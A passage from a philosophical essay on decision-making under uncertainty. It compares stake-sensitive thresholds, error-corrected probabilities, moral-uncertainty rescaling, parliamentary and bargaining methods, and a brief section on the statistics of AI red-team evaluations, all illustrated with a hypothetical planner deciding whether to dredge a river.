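It also matters whose model the planner uses. Hypothesis 4 isn't outlandish to a resident who sincerely believes it, and if the planner uses its designers' model, they can remove inconvenient hypotheses by calling them strange. Kaczmarek's principle permits but doesn't require an agent to ignore outlandish possibilities, and he leans towards letting people take a chance on them if they wish. That suits someone deciding what to do with her own pocket change, but a planner acting for a whole valley would need to know when to use that permission. Residents who disagree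 about hypothesis 4 will probably also disagree about that.

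## Letting the stakes set the cutoff

Every cutoff so far is the same for all decisions, however important. A planner could sensibly ignore a 0.1% chance that moving a bench will annoy someone, but not a 0.1% chance that a new drain will poison the town's water. The decision theorist Brian Hill has developed a rule that requires us to be more confident in a belief before relying on it when more is at stake.

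### Hill's rule

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) imagines a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor settles on a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 that the fumes will reach the fields, and he approves the factory. The project then falls through, and someone proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates, because he trusts the estimate enough to approve the factory but not enough to approve the modified maize.

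Hill restates the two decisions as bets on an urn with a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows that between one and 10,000 of the balls are red. His advisers, who haven't counted them, estimate that at most ten are red. The small bet pays 10,000 dollars if a blue ball is drawn and loses 1 million dollars if a red one is. In the large bet, both amounts are a thousand times larger.

| Bet | Lowest expected value if he trusts his advisers | Lowest expected value if he uses only what he knows |
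|---|---|---|
| Small | 9,989.90 dollars | −100 dollars |
| Large | 9,989,900 dollars | −100,000 dollars |

Someone who maximises expected value with fixed probabilities, and has no special dislike of large losses, takes both bets or neither. Someone who applies the economists' worst-case rule to a fixed set of probabilities does the same. Hill's governor can take the small bet and refuse the large one, because he relies on his advisers only when he has less to lose.

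The confidence ranking, one of the rule's two formal parts, is a family of nested sets of probability distributions. The governor holds a belief such as "at most ten balls are red" with a given level of confidence if every distribution in the set for that level supports it. Larger sets contain more disagreement, so fewer beliefs meet this condition. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares the sets to a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, then all professors, then all active researchers, then everyone.

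The other part is a function D, the cautiousness coefficient, which assigns a set to each level of stakes and never assigns a smaller set to higher stakes. In the version that Hill studies most closely, the stakes σ of an option f are the size of its worst possible result, and its score is its lowest expected value across the assigned set:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in D(\sigma(f))} \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)), \qquad \sigma(f) = -\min_s u(f(s))$$

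Here u(f(s)) is the value of option f in state s, and s runs over every state the decision maker doesn't treat as impossible.

Statistical confidence levels provide a ready-made way to rank probability ranges. In one of Hill's examples, the 95% confidence interval for a reactor part's chance of failure is 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99% interval is 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer at a smelting plant might plan for 0.0005. At a nuclear plant, where failure would be far worse, she might insist on the 99.9% interval, which has a still higher upper limit.

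Separating the two parts removes an ambiguity in the economists' worst-case rule, where a narrow set can reflect either good information or a high tolerance for uncertainty. In Hill's version, the ranking represents what people believe and the function represents how cautious they want to be. Two people with the same ranking can make opposite choices about the same billion-dollar bet because their functions differ. Hill suggests that in public decisions experts should supply the ranking and policymakers the function. For the river, ecologists and engineers would judge how well the evidence supports each hypothesis, and the residents would decide how much support a decision of a given size requires.

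Experts in some fields already grade their confidence. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimate of how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The panel has high confidence that the figure is virtually certain to exceed 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. Someone designing a sea wall for a nuclear plant might decide that medium confidence isn't enough and plan for warming above 5°C. Hill (2022) describes how people should revise a ranking when evidence goes against it.

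Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply the rule to insurance prices based on an ensemble of hurricane models. The models disagree, so an insurer has to decide how many to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three most trusted models put the annual chance of a claim at 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.2%, and two less trusted ones at 3% and 4%. For a single house insured for 100,000 dollars, the insurer might use only the first three and charge 2,200 dollars before costs. For a billion dollars of property on one coast, where a single storm could bankrupt the company, it might use all five and charge 40 million dollars instead of 22 million.

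An insurer can rank hurricane models by how well they fit past storms. The river planner can rank its hypotheses only by their posterior probabilities, because it has no record of past harms against which to test hypothesis 3 (dredging destroys something precious that nobody listed) or hypothesis 4 (any disturbance of a river is an immense wrong).

### The river with a sliding cutoff

We can keep the worst-case rule and let the probability threshold depend on the stakes of each option. For example, the planner could count only hypotheses with a probability of at least 1% when an option could lose less than 100 points, and lower the threshold to 0.05% when it could lose more.

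The sliding threshold improves on a fixed one when the far-fetched hypothesis is mild. Suppose hypothesis 4 treats disturbing the river as a loss of only 1 point. The worst-case rule still forbids any works if it includes all four hypotheses, and it recommends full dredging if it includes only hypotheses 1 and 2. Under the sliding threshold, partial works could lose at most 1 point, so the planner applies the 1% threshold to them, ignores hypothesis 4 and scores them at 5. Full dredging could lose 10,000 points, so the planner applies the lower threshold, counts hypothesis 3 and scores full dredging at −10,000. The planner therefore chooses partial works. No fixed threshold leads to this choice unless a tie-break favours it.

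With the original hypothesis 4, the improvement disappears. Partial works could now lose a million points, so the planner applies the lower threshold to them. Hypothesis 4 passes that threshold, which applies only because of the loss hypothesis 4 predicts, so the planner leaves the river alone.

Hill's governor doesn't face this problem because nobody disputes how bad a red ball would be. Only its probability is uncertain, so he can measure the stakes before deciding whose estimates to trust. Value hypotheses differ on the size of the loss itself. If the planner uses the largest loss that any hypothesis predicts, it has already accepted the most extreme hypothesis's estimate of the stakes.

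A more literal reading of Hill's rule gives the same result. It treats the four hypotheses as the states, and the sets contain different probability distributions over them. If the smallest set contains only the planner's posterior, every larger set contains it too, so no option can score above its expected value under that posterior. That value is about −994 for partial works and 0 for no change, so the planner chooses no change however the planner's function is set.

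### Other ways to measure the stakes

Hill presents the worst result as one of many measures of stakes and lists several others. The next table shows how some of them work with the same two thresholds. We added the last row, where we class full dredging as high-stakes because it is extensive and hard to reverse, and the other two options as low-stakes.

| Measure of stakes | Choice if hypothesis 4 predicts a loss of 1 | Choice if it predicts a loss of 1,000,000 |
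|---|---|---|
| Worst result of the option | Partial works | No change |
| Worst result of any option available | No change | No change |
| Gap between the option's best and worst results | Partial works | No change |
| Best result of the option | Full dredging | Full dredging |
| Worst result among hypotheses above 1% | Full dredging | Full dredging |
| Physical extent and reversibility | Partial works | Partial works |

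Measuring the stakes across all available options has an odd effect. Even with the mild hypothesis 4, having full dredging as an option makes the lower threshold apply to partial works, and the loss of 1 then rules them out. If full dredging is unavailable, the planner accepts partial works.

Setting the threshold by the gap between the best and worst results creates a different problem. Suppose partial works turn out to be worth 600 points under hypothesis 1 instead of 6, while everything else stays the same and hypothesis 4 is still mild. The gap grows from 7 to 601, so the planner lowers its threshold, counts hypothesis 4 and refuses the works. Making the works more beneficial has led the planner to reject them. Using only the worst result avoids this, since making an option better can never make its worst result worse.

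The best and worst results among probable hypotheses leave out both hypothesis 3 and hypothesis 4. They remove domination because they leave out the tail harm.

Only physical extent and reversibility lead to partial works in both columns, and they do so without depending on a narrow range of numbers. This is because the planner can assess them without consulting the disputed hypotheses. Hill gives some independent support for using irreversibility as a measure, noting that it raises the stakes because we can't undo tomorrow what we do today. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses a related idea from Richard Posner, who defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with the events before it. People often carry out small works on rivers, but they seldom dredge a whole channel at once.

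This protection has two gaps. If the precious thing lies where the planner wants to do partial works, the planner will class the works as low-stakes, ignore the warning and destroy the thing. And someone who holds hypothesis 4 would say that the classification assumes she is wrong, because she thinks even a small disturbance is serious. The planner still has to judge which hypotheses count, but now does so when classifying options. This is probably easier, since residents can discuss the size of a project without agreeing on what rivers are worth.

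Any measure of the stakes also depends on where one outcome ends and the next begins. Stefánsson contrasts the 155 deaths in the Kaprun train accident in Austria with the same number of deaths spread over a hundred road accidents. If a catastrophe is any outcome below some level of value, the road deaths may count as a catastrophe when they all result from a single decision to raise the speed limit, but not when we treat them as a hundred separate events. Similarly, a planner could split the dredging of a river into forty small contracts, each of which might then count as low-stakes.

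### When the bar falls in proportion to the loss

Two thresholds are crude, and it is tempting to let the bar fall smoothly. If a loss ten times larger needs a tenth of the probability to count, the planner admits a hypothesis exactly when its probability times its predicted loss reaches some fixed number k:

$$p \ge \frac{k}{\text{loss}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \times \text{loss} \ge k$$

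For hypothesis 3 the product is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10. For hypothesis 4 it is 1,000. Suppose the planner always counts hypotheses 1 and 2. With k above 1,000, it ignores both improbable hypotheses and dredges the channel. With k between 10 and 1,000, it counts only hypothesis 4 of the two, and with k at 10 or below it counts both. Either way, it leaves the river alone. No value of k counts hypothesis 3, the warning about the channel, without also counting hypothesis 4, the far-fetched prohibition. The same is true of any probability cutoff that falls as the loss grows, because the two hypotheses are equally probable and hypothesis 4 predicts the larger loss.

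The rule also makes a hypothesis easier to admit if its predicted loss is exaggerated. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion passes the cutoff at k = 1,000 if it predicts a loss of 10^15 points. It then has more influence than it would under expected value, since no benefit can outweigh the predicted loss.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a principle of this kind for public risks, that a low probability is enough to demand attention when the possible harm is very large. It considers the objection that the principle would prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed a big enough harm. It replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, its main subject, because the claimed probabilities of disaster there are far from tiny. That may be a good reply about AI, but it doesn't help a planner facing hypothesis 4, which has a small probability and a large claimed harm.

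The planner could let the cutoff fall as stakes rise, but never below a floor of, say, one in 10,000. The floor would exclude anything less probable, however large the claimed loss. For the largest stakes, this is a fixed threshold, as arbitrary as those in the previous section. Hypotheses 3 and 4 are both above the floor, so it doesn't separate them either.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

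All these rules treat the probability of a hypothesis as a number we can trust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we often can't when the number is tiny. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives this probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let r be the report's figure, f the chance that its argument is flawed, and q the chance of the catastrophe if it is. The probability we want is then

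$$(1-f)\,r + f\,q$$

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and authors can make serious mistakes without having to retract. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction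 in lithium-7.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, an influential analysis with about 30 steps put the risk from such matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

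The argument did contain a flaw. It took the survival of the Earth and the Moon under natural cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but ignored that nobody would be around to observe a universe in which planets like ours had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless. I think this supports the claim that safety arguments contain undetected flaws, but it also suggests that a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so q may be very low.

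For the Large Hadron Collider, the paper uses an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so the risk from a flawed safety argument must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be less than 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think nobody could justify a figure that low without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the collider, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. With odds that low, the formula's result depends almost entirely on the chance of a mistake.

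The best defence is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments in sequence, each needed only if those before it fail. Black holes from the collider should decay at once. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't. And even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see.

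### What this means for a computed posterior

A posterior is right only if the list of hypotheses contains something near the truth, the prior is sensible, the model of how people behave is adequate and the code has no bugs. Suppose the planner's software gives hypothesis 3 a probability of one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the software's model is badly wrong, and a 10% chance in that case that the channel holds something precious, we should use a probability of about 0.001, the figure in the river table.

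A cutoff much smaller than the chance of such a flaw therefore gives false precision. The pessimistic agent needed a β of about ten nines to guard against an event that takes only 20 bits to describe. That number is meaningful for an idealised agent, but no engineer could vouch for a real posterior to ten decimal places. The alpha guarantee likewise covers bad luck in the evidence, not mistakes in the software.

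The correction also raises the credibility of hypothesis 4 and every other strange hypothesis on the list, because a flawed calculation could have gone wrong about any of them. Ord and colleagues consider the similar objection that their argument would forbid us to drop a pencil because we can't prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could do this, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would, and the expected losses balance. This reply works for a planner that averages. A worst-case planner counts losses and ignores offsetting gains, so if it considered both possibilities, it would have no acceptable option.

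They also apply their argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take reports at face value, a reported probability of one in a billion still rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10 million.

### Rounding tiny probabilities to zero

Hayley Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats the same unreliable numbers in the opposite way. She separates known chances from uncertainty about how the world works. We know the chance that a roulette wheel lands on 12 at a regulated casino, but at an unfamiliar one the wheel may be rigged, so our probability also reflects our ignorance. She leaves open whether we should ever ignore small known chances, but thinks we can be justified in ignoring small probabilities that reflect our ignorance.

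Her argument rests on how finely evidence can distinguish between probabilities. A weather forecast may separate a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Evidence about very improbable events is usually coarser still. If it fits any probability from zero to one in 900 million, choosing one in a billion adds precision the evidence doesn't have, and she thinks we may sometimes act as if the probability were zero.

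On this view, the threshold sits where the evidence can no longer distinguish between probabilities, so it varies with how much we know. Suppose the river planner's only evidence on hypothesis 3 is that 200 similar channels were dredged without harm. This rules out harm rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish 0.1% from 1% or from zero. The planner would then be allowed to round hypothesis 3 down to zero and dredge.

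Clatterbuck doesn't accept every such conclusion. If a missile has between a zero and a one in 900 million chance of stopping an asteroid that would otherwise end all life, she says rounding down to zero seems reckless. Wasting money on a missile is a much smaller mistake than failing to stop the asteroid, so we have practical reasons to act on a higher figure in the range. Rounding down is more acceptable when acting could also bring improbable dangers. For example, a terrorist might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards Earth. The decision would then depend on tiny differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate.

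So the two papers disagree less than it seems. Both hold that the exact value of a tiny probability shouldn't be trusted, and both let improbable dangers cancel out when they point in opposite directions. When the dangers are all on one side, Ord and colleagues would raise the probability, and the Rethink Priorities essay leans toward doing the same.

This suggests separating the river hypotheses by how plausible their opposites are, rather than by their own probability. Hypothesis 4 has a plausible opposite, that leaving a river unimproved when people need it is an immense wrong. If the evidence doesn't show which is more probable, the planner can round both down. Hypothesis 3 is more one-sided. Dredging could uncover something precious, but dredging is destructive, so it is much more likely to destroy it. If the planner keeps hypothesis 3 and drops hypothesis 4, the worst-case rule leads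 to partial works.

The test's reliability depends on how good the search for mirror images is. The resident who holds hypothesis 4 may reply that real people share her view, while someone invented the opposite one to cancel it. If the planner gives the mirror image less probability for that reason, the two hypotheses no longer cancel out.

### A bar that comes from costs

One field that has to set such a bar in practice is the safety testing of AI models. In red-team evaluations, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and count how often they succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the bar from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L.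 If those odds were O₀ before testing, the test result has to multiply them by at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The test result then has to cut those odds to 1 to 100. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model misbehaves at some rate p with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. Observing n independent trials without harm multiplies the odds of the higher rate by ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n, so setting this factor to 1/100 gives the number of clean trials required.

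| Harm rate under the unsafe hypothesis | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean result on all of them multiplies the odds by only 0.77. If the prompts come in families of ten similar ones, even a correlation of 0.1 within each family makes them equivalent to only about 274 independent prompts.

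When the stakes set the cutoff, nobody has to choose it by hand. In the river case, wrongly dredging the channel loses 10,006 points compared with partial works, while wrongly holding back from dredging loses 4. Hypothesis 3 therefore matters if its odds against hypothesis 1 exceed about 1 in 2,500, and they are roughly 1 in 900. But this method is another form of expected value reasoning, so hypothesis 4 still rules out partial works because the stakes under it are enormous.

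Clean trials can lower the probability of a hypothesis about harm rates, but Kaur shows that a test provides evidence only to the extent that competing hypotheses predict different results. Hypothesis 3 may predict the same results as its rivals until someone dredges the channel, and hypothesis 4 may always do so, so clean trials can leave the odds of both unchanged.

Where hypotheses do predict different results, improving the tests helps more than running more of them. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled team succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10%. Three independent failures by this team are enough to meet the 1-in-100 standard.

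The worry about flawed calculations applies here too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the scoring software is broken and never records harm. For the 1-in-1,000 case, 9,204 clean trials would cut the odds by a factor of 100 if the scorer were sure to work, but by our calculation they now cut them only in half. Even the safer model would produce a clean record only about 1% of the time, so a broken scorer explains the record about as well as safety does. Further clean trials would make a broken scorer more likely and provide even less evidence of safety. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model that developers know to be unsafe, which would also reveal a scorer that never records anything.

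## Limiting how much one hypothesis can weigh

Every cutoff so far either keeps a hypothesis or discards it. Another approach keeps every hypothesis but limits how much each one can affect the choice. Philosophers developed it for moral uncertainty, in which someone doesn't know which moral theory is right and gives each one a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1). The same approach can be applied to the planner's value hypotheses.

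### Doug's lie

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend expected value as the default, with credences as the weights, but show that one theory can determine the result even when its credence is tiny. In their example, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, which judges acts by the wellbeing they produce and scores the lie at 9.99. But he gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory on which nothing can justify a lie. If that theory makes a lie infinitely bad, lying has an expected value of minus infinity, even at a credence of one in a trillion.

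The philosopher Jacob Ross has suggested that Doug could accept this result or refuse to give such theories any real credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. Against the first, they argue that Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options can then be infinitely bad, and expected value gives no answer. Against the second, they argue that no evidence could raise a credence of zero, although Doug can easily imagine evidence for absolutism, such as all his intellectual peers accepting it after long reflection.

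Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. They add that the result depends on how Doug matches the two theories' scales. He assumed that both theories give a life the same value. If he assumes instead that they agree about how bad a lie is, the ten lives easily outweigh the lie. By their calculation, he should lie if he gives this second way of matching at least 1/99 as much credence as he gives absolutism.

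The river table makes a similar assumption, since it measures hypothesis 4's immense wrong in the same points as the benefits of dredging. Suppose hypotheses 1 to 3 also assign a small value, 0.01 points, to leaving a river undisturbed for its own sake, and we set this equal to hypothesis 4's 1,000,000. Every ordinary value then grows by a factor of 100 million. A chance of about two in a million that this scale is right is enough to give partial works the highest expected value. But an improbable choice of scale, rather than an improbable hypothesis, now determines the best option.

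### Giving every hypothesis the same range

If nobody knows how two theories' scales compare, we could stipulate that they are equal. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the river example, we set each hypothesis's best option to 1 and its worst to 0.

| Value hypothesis | Posterior probability | A: full dredging | B: partial works | C: no change |
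|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large benefit | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2. Smaller benefit | 0.098 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3. Dredging destroys something precious | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.9994 |
| 4. Any disturbance is an immense wrong | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.998 | 0.611 | 0.002 |

After the rescaling, hypothesis 4 no longer dominates the decision, because its million-point loss counts for no more than hypothesis 1's 10-point benefit. But the planner now dredges the whole channel, because the rescaling also shrinks the loss under hypothesis 3. That loss would not change the planner's choice until hypothesis 3's probability reached about 28%.

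Rescaling within one decision also hides how much is at stake in it, so we could instead give every theory the same range between its best and worst outcomes across all possible decisions. MacAskill and colleagues show that this lets an improbable theory dominate again. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into right and wrong. Equal ranges make one lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony. On this approach, she should refuse to lie to a murderer at her door even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

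They prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. In practice, we subtract each theory's mean μ from its values x and divide by the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

One of their two arguments for equalising variance is geometric. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. In their formal setting, this distance is the theory's standard deviation multiplied by a constant that is the same for every theory. Equalising variance therefore gives equal influence to theories with equal credence. It also corrects the Sophie case, because a theory that puts every act at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range, so the rescaling compresses it more than a theory with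 the same range and less variance.

In the single river decision, equal variance still leads to full dredging, and hypothesis 3 would need a probability of about 30% to prevent it.

Rescaling does help against another kind of domination, which doesn't require large stakes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism but gives 0.01% credence to the view that one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a stranger's headache. The second view doesn't rank these options, so we could complete it by assigning them any values, such as a trillion for preventing the headache and 1 for saving the lives. If she needs every completion to agree, she can never say that saving the lives is better. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the invented values are on the same scale as utilitarianism's. Once the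 completions are rescaled, none could outweigh the hundred lives at 0.01% credence.

### Combining hypotheses that already share a scale

Rescaling is meant for theories that can't be compared with each other. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) follows MacAskill's advice to combine comparable theories by expected value, treat the result as one theory, and only then rescale.

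This changes the river decision. Hypotheses 1 and 3 differ on what lies in the channel but could easily match on how much such things matter, so it makes sense to measure them in the same points. Combining hypotheses 1 to 3 gives a single hypothesis with probability 0.999, under which full dredging is worth about −0.3, partial works 5.9 and no change 0. After we rescale it against hypothesis 4, partial works score 0.999, no change 0.05 and full dredging 0.

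The result doesn't depend on a carefully chosen threshold. Partial works would still rank first if hypothesis 4 had a probability of 48%, and they rank above dredging until the probability of hypothesis 3 falls below about 0.038%, as under ordinary expected value.

This method depends on putting hypothesis 4 in a group of its own. A resident might say that disturbing the river is as bad as killing a thousand people, which puts her view on the same scale as everyone else's. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons often make sense, and if the planner accepts hers, hypothesis 4 joins the others and dominates the sum again. A far-fetched factual claim is even harder to put in a separate group, because someone who believes that the river is conscious and that dredging would cause it immense pain agrees with everyone else about how bad pain is.

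### A parliament of hypotheses

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop a suggestion by Nick Bostrom. Each of a person's moral theories is represented in an imaginary parliament by delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before voting.

"The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty" favours proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with small parties. Since a real lottery would sometimes choose something almost nobody wants, the delegates negotiate as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. The delegates must not know this, because a majority that knew would have no reason to concede anything.

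In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and favours pork pie, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates and favours clams, 10% to one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 20% to one that forbids pork. They think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

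A theory's power in the parliament depends only on credence, so assigning extreme stakes to every choice doesn't increase it. For the river, a parliament of 1,000 has 900 delegates for hypothesis 1, 98 for hypothesis 2 and one each for hypotheses 3 and 4. Hypothesis 3's delegate would vote for partial works, and her vote has a one in 1,000 chance of reducing the outcome for hypothesis 1's delegates by 4 points. They would therefore give up at most 0.004 points for her vote. If the benefits are spread evenly along a ten-kilometre channel, that means leaving four metres of the river undredged.

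She can do better if the parliament decides many things at once. Suppose it has 1,000 other decisions to make, and in each she prefers an option that is 4 points worse for the majority. Her votes on all 1,000 are worth about 4 points to the majority, which is what it loses if it accepts partial works instead of full dredging. So she can trade her influence on the other decisions to protect this channel.

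Hypothesis 4's delegate has the same influence but wants every river left alone. If 100 of the decisions concern rivers, and the majority loses 10 points for each river spared, she can't get even one spared. This separates her hypothesis from the warning, which concerns only one place.

The trade has some demanding requirements:

- The parliament must decide everything together or keep promises made in earlier sessions. Newberry and Ord see a dilemma here, because separate small decisions allow no such trades and one vast decision about everything is too complex to give practical guidance.
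- The small party needs something to sell. Hypothesis 3 agrees with hypothesis 1 about everything except this channel, so its delegate would vote with the majority anyway and has nothing to offer.
- The delegate must know which channel to protect. A hypothesis that something precious lies in some river or other is as spread out as hypothesis 4.
- A far-fetched hypothesis must not be equally narrow. If hypothesis 4 prohibited works on this river only, its delegate could save her votes for it too.

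Rescaling the variance across many decisions has a similar effect without negotiation, and it removes the second requirement. Suppose the planner faces many decisions like this one, and hypothesis 3 agrees with hypothesis 1 in all of them except this channel. The variance of hypothesis 3 is then mostly modest, so its one large loss stays large after rescaling. By our calculation, the planner chooses partial works here once there are more than about 230,000 decisions. But if hypothesis 4 forbade works on this river only, it would block them once there were about 490,000 decisions, and adding more decisions would only increase its influence.

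A parliament's preferences can also form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles almost unavoidable for any method that escapes fanaticism.

### Bargaining over the river

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula from bargaining theory, the asymmetric Nash solution. Each theory is a player with credence p_i. The solution is the plan x that maximises

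$$\prod_i \left(u_i(x)-d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

where u_i(x) is the plan's value under theory i, and d_i is the value that theory i gives to the disagreement point, which is what happens if the players fail to agree. A plan qualifies only if no player does worse than at that point, and it may be a lottery between options.

The formula doesn't need a common scale for the theories, because doubling one theory's units multiplies every option's score by the same amount. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent. The formula also favours compromise. If one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a third is worth 0.7 to both, the third wins whenever each theory has a credence of at least 30%.

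But theories don't really bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the disagreement point, and the river decision depends heavily on which one we choose.

| Disagreement point | A: full dredging | B: partial works | C: no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The worst result for each hypothesis | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
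| A random hypothesis decides, chosen by credence | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the disagreement point is leaving the river alone, hypothesis 4, however low its credence, vetoes every plan that involves any works. The other two disagreement points make dredging almost certain. None of the three makes partial works likely, because hypothesis 3 either faces a veto or has almost no bargaining power.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call bargaining only "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism than expected value. In 2019 they tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of expected value. In the version of the paper published in 2024, they leave open whether bargaining is better than expected value when the theories' scales are matched by structure, as in rescaling.

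Splitting resources avoids having to choose a single theory to act on. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses dividing donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although earlier accounts of moral uncertainty didn't support it.

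A planner with 1,000 similar rivers could do the same by dredging 998, doing partial works on one for hypothesis 3 and leaving one alone for hypothesis 4. If the partial works are on the channel that hypothesis 3 concerns, the precious thing survives and nearly all the rivers still get dredged. A planner with one river could divide only the channel itself, and the precious thing would survive only if the planner happened to spare the right stretch.

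### Trolleys on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) made an early attempt to train agents with several moral theories at once. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless someone intervenes and harms somebody else. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology, which judges acts by rules, counted only harms the agent caused.

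In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode and learns when to use them. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. In variance voting, the program computes each theory's votes from its values after rescaling by the variance, so the theory can't choose them.

In the first test, the agent could flip a switch to divert the trolley towards one bystander. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won whether X was small or large, because each theory used its whole budget on the only decision. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolley problems in each episode, with the stakes of the second unknown during the first. The theories saved votes when the first problem mattered little, and the agent's choice depended somewhat on X. This is modest experimental support for saving influence for the decision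 that matters most, although training was unstable and the results were uneven. Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single decision.

The second test offered a compromise.

| Theory | Push a man onto the track | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting practically never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, because the stronger theory always got its first choice. It sometimes did when the theories were trained without knowing which opponent they faced, so tactical voting was part of the problem. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the two credences were fairly close.

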